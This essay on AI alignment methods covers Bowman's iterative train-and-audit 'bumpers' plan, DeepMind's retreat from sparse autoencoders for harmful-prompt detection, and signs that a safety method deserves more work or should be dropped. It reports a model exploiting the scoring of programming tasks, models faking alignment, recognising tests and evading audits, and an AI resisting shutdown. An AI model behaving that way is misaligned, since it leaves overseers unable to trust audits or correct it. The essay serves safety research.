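Samuel Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has turned repeated refinement into a procedure. In Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, he compares safeguards to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers may fail to align a model at the first attempt, but they can try to catch the failure and correct it. The plan is for AI systems about as capable as human experts, and has seven steps:

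1. Developers train a model to be helpful, honest and harmless, using methods such as RLHF.
2. At several points during this training, they audit the model with many different methods.
3. If they find a warning sign, such as a model that pretends to be aligned, they look for the cause. They may read training records, test earlier versions of the model or run small experiments.
4. They rewind the training to a point before the problem arose.
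5. They change whatever seems to have caused it, for example a badly designed reward, and train the model again.
6. They repeat the process until the audits find no more warning signs. If the model keeps failing in the same way, they change plans and try to explain why alignment seems out of reach.
7. They release the model but continue to monitor it. A serious warning sign sends them back to the third step.

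This plan differs from simple patching because developers look for the cause of a failure. If an audit shows that a model lies about its mistakes, developers could train it on the audit's questions until it passes, but it might still lie elsewhere. If they discover that one training task rewarded lying, they can remove the task. Bowman asks only for enough understanding to fix the cause, not a full theory of what went wrong.

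He gives a limited example from Anthropic's own work. Tests on partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 showed that the model was exploiting the scoring of programming tasks. Changes to the training reduced the problem but didn't remove it, and the released model still took unwanted shortcuts.

The plan relies on two predictions: that the process will end after fairly few repetitions, and that a model which then passes the audits will very probably be aligned. Bowman isn't certain of either. He accepts that following the plan largely means giving up on rigorous arguments for safety, but he doubts that researchers will understand alignment well enough to provide them in time.

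### How repetition favours models that pass the audits

Suppose an audit passes every aligned model and misses 5% of misaligned ones. If developers keep training new models until one passes, each new attempt gives a misaligned model another chance to get through.

| Share of attempts that produce an aligned model | Average number of attempts until one passes | Chance that the model that passes is misaligned |
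|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5% |
| 10% | 7 | 31% |
| 1% | 17 | 83% |

The audit is equally good in every row, but a pass is much weaker evidence of alignment when aligned models are rare. Developers should therefore be more suspicious of a model that passes after a long run of failures.

Better audits help a great deal. If developers used six independent audits that each missed 20% of misaligned models, only about one misaligned model in 16,000 would get past all six. Even in the last row, the chance that the successful model was misaligned would fall to about 0.6%, compared with 80% for two such audits. Bowman thinks that developers with a full set of excellent audits might be able to repeat the process thousands of times, while those with two or three might fail after a handful of attempts. Since audits may share blind spots, a handful is the safer guide until developers have measured the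 overlap.

The table's figures are calculated as if each attempt were independent of earlier ones. But a correct diagnosis should make the next attempt more likely to produce an aligned model. A mistaken one may only teach the model to avoid the audit, which raises the share of misaligned models that the audit misses. Bowman recommends adding new audits late in the process if many attempts are needed, since the earlier attempts can't have selected for models that pass them.

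He also wants red teams that know about every audit to build a misaligned model designed to pass them all. Success would show that the audits are inadequate, but failure would be only weak evidence of safety, because a model can be misaligned in many other ways. Some warning signs also cast doubt on the audits, such as evidence from a model's internal computations that it is carefully considering how to evade researchers' tests.

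In Anthropic's essay, Bowman expects the plan to start failing once AI systems reason much better than people. Existing training methods may then no longer produce aligned models, so the cycle of training and auditing might never end. A system much better than people at reasoning about AI safety might also evade the audits in ways no human tester would have thought of, so passing them would prove little. Bowman hopes that earlier, aligned systems could by then do much of the research needed to replace the plan. Models are getting better at recognising tests, which suggests that some audits may weaken well before that point.

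### Why Google DeepMind turned away from sparse autoencoders

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders (SAEs) a lower priority. An SAE represents a model's activations, *x*, as a sum of a few features chosen from a very large set:

*x* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ

Here each *d* is a fixed pattern of activations and each *z* is the strength of that pattern. Most strengths are zero for any given text. Researchers train the SAE to make the sum as close to *x* as possible while using few features, hoping each feature will correspond to a concept people can understand.

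Nobody knows a language model's true concepts, so researchers can't check directly whether an SAE has found them. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore asked whether SAEs were useful for a practical task, detecting harmful requests. They compared SAEs with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each activation.

The researchers trained both kinds of classifier on 4,046 examples, some containing jailbreaks, and tested them on 3,850 examples from other sources, with two jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training. The test also included prompts that looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to rewrite a dangerous question in capital letters. The researchers expected SAEs to do better on this unfamiliar material, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on chance patterns.

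The opposite happened. The linear probe ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one more than 99.9% of the time. A classifier that used one SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. With about 20 features it did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe also did worse when it used the SAE's approximation instead of the original activations, so the SAE was losing relevant information.

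SAEs did help in one way, by revealing through their features that all the questions in the data were harmless and all the harmful prompts were instructions. A classifier could therefore have scored well by looking for question marks. Smith and colleagues corrected this before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe as well.

The team considered these results disappointing but not enough to justify the decision alone. Other researchers had reached similar conclusions:

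- Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, matched several apparent successes of SAEs with simpler methods, including the discovery of misleading patterns in data.
- Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, found that even simple methods were better than SAEs at steering a model's output.
- *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that a more accurate approximation of the activations may not make an SAE more useful, although researchers had often tried to improve SAEs on that measure.

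Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were a great advance, it shouldn't be so hard to find realistic tasks on which they beat simpler methods. They stopped most fundamental work on SAEs "for the moment", but kept SAEs for tasks such as investigating strange behaviour in models. They said they might resume the work if someone made significant progress on the known faults or found an important and manageable new direction. They admitted it is extremely hard to tell fundamental faults from fixable ones.

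### Objections and later evidence

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, thought the experiment tested whether classifiers work better on unfamiliar data when they use only a few concepts, and he doubted that it tested SAEs at all. In his view, even a perfect SAE might have lost to a linear probe. He thought the result should make people less optimistic about interpretability in general, at least for tasks that simple classifiers can do.

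Marks thinks interpretability is more promising where developers can't collect data that separate good reasoning from bad. For example, they may want to know whether a model is giving the answer it believes or the answer it expects people to believe. Another commenter doubted that this would happen often if developers tried hard to collect the data.

Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, replied that the decision was based on several failures together, and that if people study SAEs because they might be useful, SAEs should help with tasks people care about. Smith and colleagues had themselves become less sure that even an ideal SAE would beat a linear probe on this task. Marks's objection therefore weakens the main experiment considerably, but weakens the wider argument less.

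Later work has mostly supported the team's doubts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two versions, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, even though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. These three found mainly the most common features, which is worrying for safety because dangerous behaviour may be rare. The fourth design recovered 43% of the features in this version and nearly all of them in the simpler one, so the choice of design matters.

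The researchers also compared normal SAEs with versions in which a major component stayed at or near its random starting values:

| Test on real language models | Partly random version | Normal SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the approximation | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well people can interpret the features (automated score) | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

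A method that has learned much more than a partly random one should do much better on tests. The small differences between normal and partly random sparse autoencoders (SAEs) show that years of rising scores on such tests would be weak evidence of progress. They don't prove that normal SAEs have learned nothing useful, because the tests may be unable to detect what they have learned.

*When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) found a similar problem with claims that SAE features let researchers control one behaviour at a time. Switching off many features sometimes produced nonsense, which an automated judge counted as unsafe. In a small model, a second judge rejected most of the apparent jailbreaks.

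Some evidence suggests that giving up SAEs completely would have been premature. *Methodological disaster zone*, a Stanford web page, mentions a later paper claiming that SAEs can outperform simple methods at steering after all. In AuditBench, SAEs helped an investigator with one hidden behaviour that plain chat usually missed. Anthropic's interpretability researchers are still developing new versions, and a June 2026 post in their *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls SAEs a valuable tool. Google DeepMind (2025) has also kept working on them, and in December 2025 it released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs and related tools for its Gemma 3 models.

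The decision to stop treating SAEs as the centre of interpretability research therefore looks right so far. The team also had a better use for its time. Linear probes had done so well that Smith and colleagues suggested them for monitoring that takes little compute, and less than a year later Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers used a probe to reduce the compute they needed. It is less clear whether SAEs will remain a minor tool, because a design that reliably recovered rare features would remove one of the main objections to them.

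### Signs that a method deserves more work

A method is a good candidate for refinement if researchers know why it fails and can address the cause. Anthropic's exchange classifier, for example, removed a known weakness of the company's 2025 design. In the shutdown example, by contrast, the programmers know exactly why the AI resists, but their penalties leave that reason in place. An explanation can also sound convincing but be wrong. Researchers can test it by using it to predict which cases a fix will correct before they try the fix.

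Fixes that hold on held-out tests and against attackers who adapt are also encouraging. If a filter that learns to stop one jailbreak also stops others its developers have never seen, they have probably fixed a more general weakness. But a held-out test becomes less independent with repeated use, and a model may behave well only because it detects that it is being tested.

Rising attack costs are a third good sign, especially for a method that can't become perfect. If the cheapest successful attack cost $100 last year and $10,000 this year, the method is improving even though attackers can still defeat it. This comparison requires equally skilled and motivated testers in both years, and the cost could fall again if AI agents learn to do work that used to take experts many hours. If the developer's costs grow faster than the attacker's, each round of refinement will add less protection per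 dollar.

### Signs that it is time to stop

The clearest sign that a method may need to be given up is a failure that keeps returning in a slightly different form. If developers ban one harmful plan and the system chooses the most similar plan still allowed, a longer list of bans is unlikely to help. Patching is also unlikely to help if small errors in a goal grow as the system optimises harder. But nearly every new method has several faults at first, and it is easy to see a pattern in unrelated ones, so researchers should say in advance what would count as the same failure. Even a real pattern may mean only that the method needs a different structure, as it did with causal models.

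Researchers should also consider giving up a method when a simpler one does the same job better. Google DeepMind's interpretability team now advises others to try the simplest methods first and design new ones only after those fail. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites work by Anthropic in which a simple form of steering was more effective than complex alternatives. Such comparisons can mislead if the task doesn't suit the more complex method, as Marks argued about SAEs. They also leave out what the weaker method adds when developers use both.

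Years of better scores without any practical benefit are another bad sign, because the scores may be measuring the wrong thing. But testing for practical benefit too early can count against a good idea, as it would have against Copernicus's. Google DeepMind's team deals with this by letting researchers explore out of curiosity for a limited time, after which they must show progress on a concrete safety-related task.

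Finally, a plan may depend on solving a problem at least as hard as the one it claims to solve. Soares thinks this is true of plans that begin by assuming a truthful AI. The objection is much stronger when critics can describe how the plan would fail than when they can only say that something will probably go wrong. A developer who can't show that a method will work on the next model shouldn't rely on it there, but researchers may still have good reason to find out whether it could work.
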